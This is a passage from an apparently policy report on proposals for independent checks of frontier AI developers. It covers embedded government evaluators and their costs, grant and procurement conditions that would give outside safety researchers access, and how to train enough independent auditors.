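Government evaluators would not need a developer's money or permission, so the draft does more than the other two to make access independent. It does less to address the fifth premise, because the evaluators would work for a government that also buys and promotes the developers' models. They could also grow close to the staff they work beside. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress separated from the government's nuclear developers in 1974, faces the same problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and moves them to a different site after at most seven years.

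Cost may be a more immediate obstacle. Ten evaluators at each of six companies would cost about $28 million a year at AVERI's planned cost per employee, slightly more than the administration has requested for the Commerce Department's whole testing centre in 2027.

None of the three proposals was close to becoming law in early December. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its unfinished bills will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

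### Developers that refuse the terms

Unlike legal requirements, a grant's conditions bind only the developers that accept the grant. OpenAI spends so much that few research grants would be large enough to persuade it to open its training records to critics.

If a developer refused the funding conditions, this would do little harm to scrutiny as long as the agency gave the money to outside researchers instead. The refusal would matter more if only that developer could do the work, because the agency might then be tempted to drop the conditions and pay for research that outsiders could not check.

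Besides awarding grants, the government buys AI models for its own staff and controls national laboratories and scientific data that developers want to work with. It could make access for outside safety researchers a condition of those arrangements too. A developer that would turn down a $10 million grant might accept this condition to keep a large federal customer. The threat to stop buying is only credible if the government can manage without that company's models, so an agency that wants to enforce its terms should keep at least two suppliers.

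### Finding people to do the checking

All of these rules depend on people who can examine a frontier developer, and most of those people work for the developers. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, acknowledge this but expect compulsory verification to create a profession, as compulsory financial audits did. They argue that nonprofits, security companies and large audit firms already have much of the relevant expertise and lack only a system that requires and rewards its use. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification organisations.

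Demand for audits would attract people to the work, though perhaps not quickly enough. If Congress required audits next year, new verifiers would recruit from METR, Apollo and university groups, which would then have fewer staff for research that no law requires. The verifiers would also recruit from the developers, which would create conflicts of interest.

Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends some of the practices of older professions, including competence checks, public registers of members and published disciplinary decisions. These would help a government remove bad auditors, but they cannot produce good ones. Partnership on AI separately asks funders to build up independent capacity, especially in nonprofits.

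A government could use a reserved share of research money to start funding doctoral students several years before the strictest audits become compulsory. If it instead cut university research before requiring audits, it would have to hire many of its auditors from the companies they were supposed to check.
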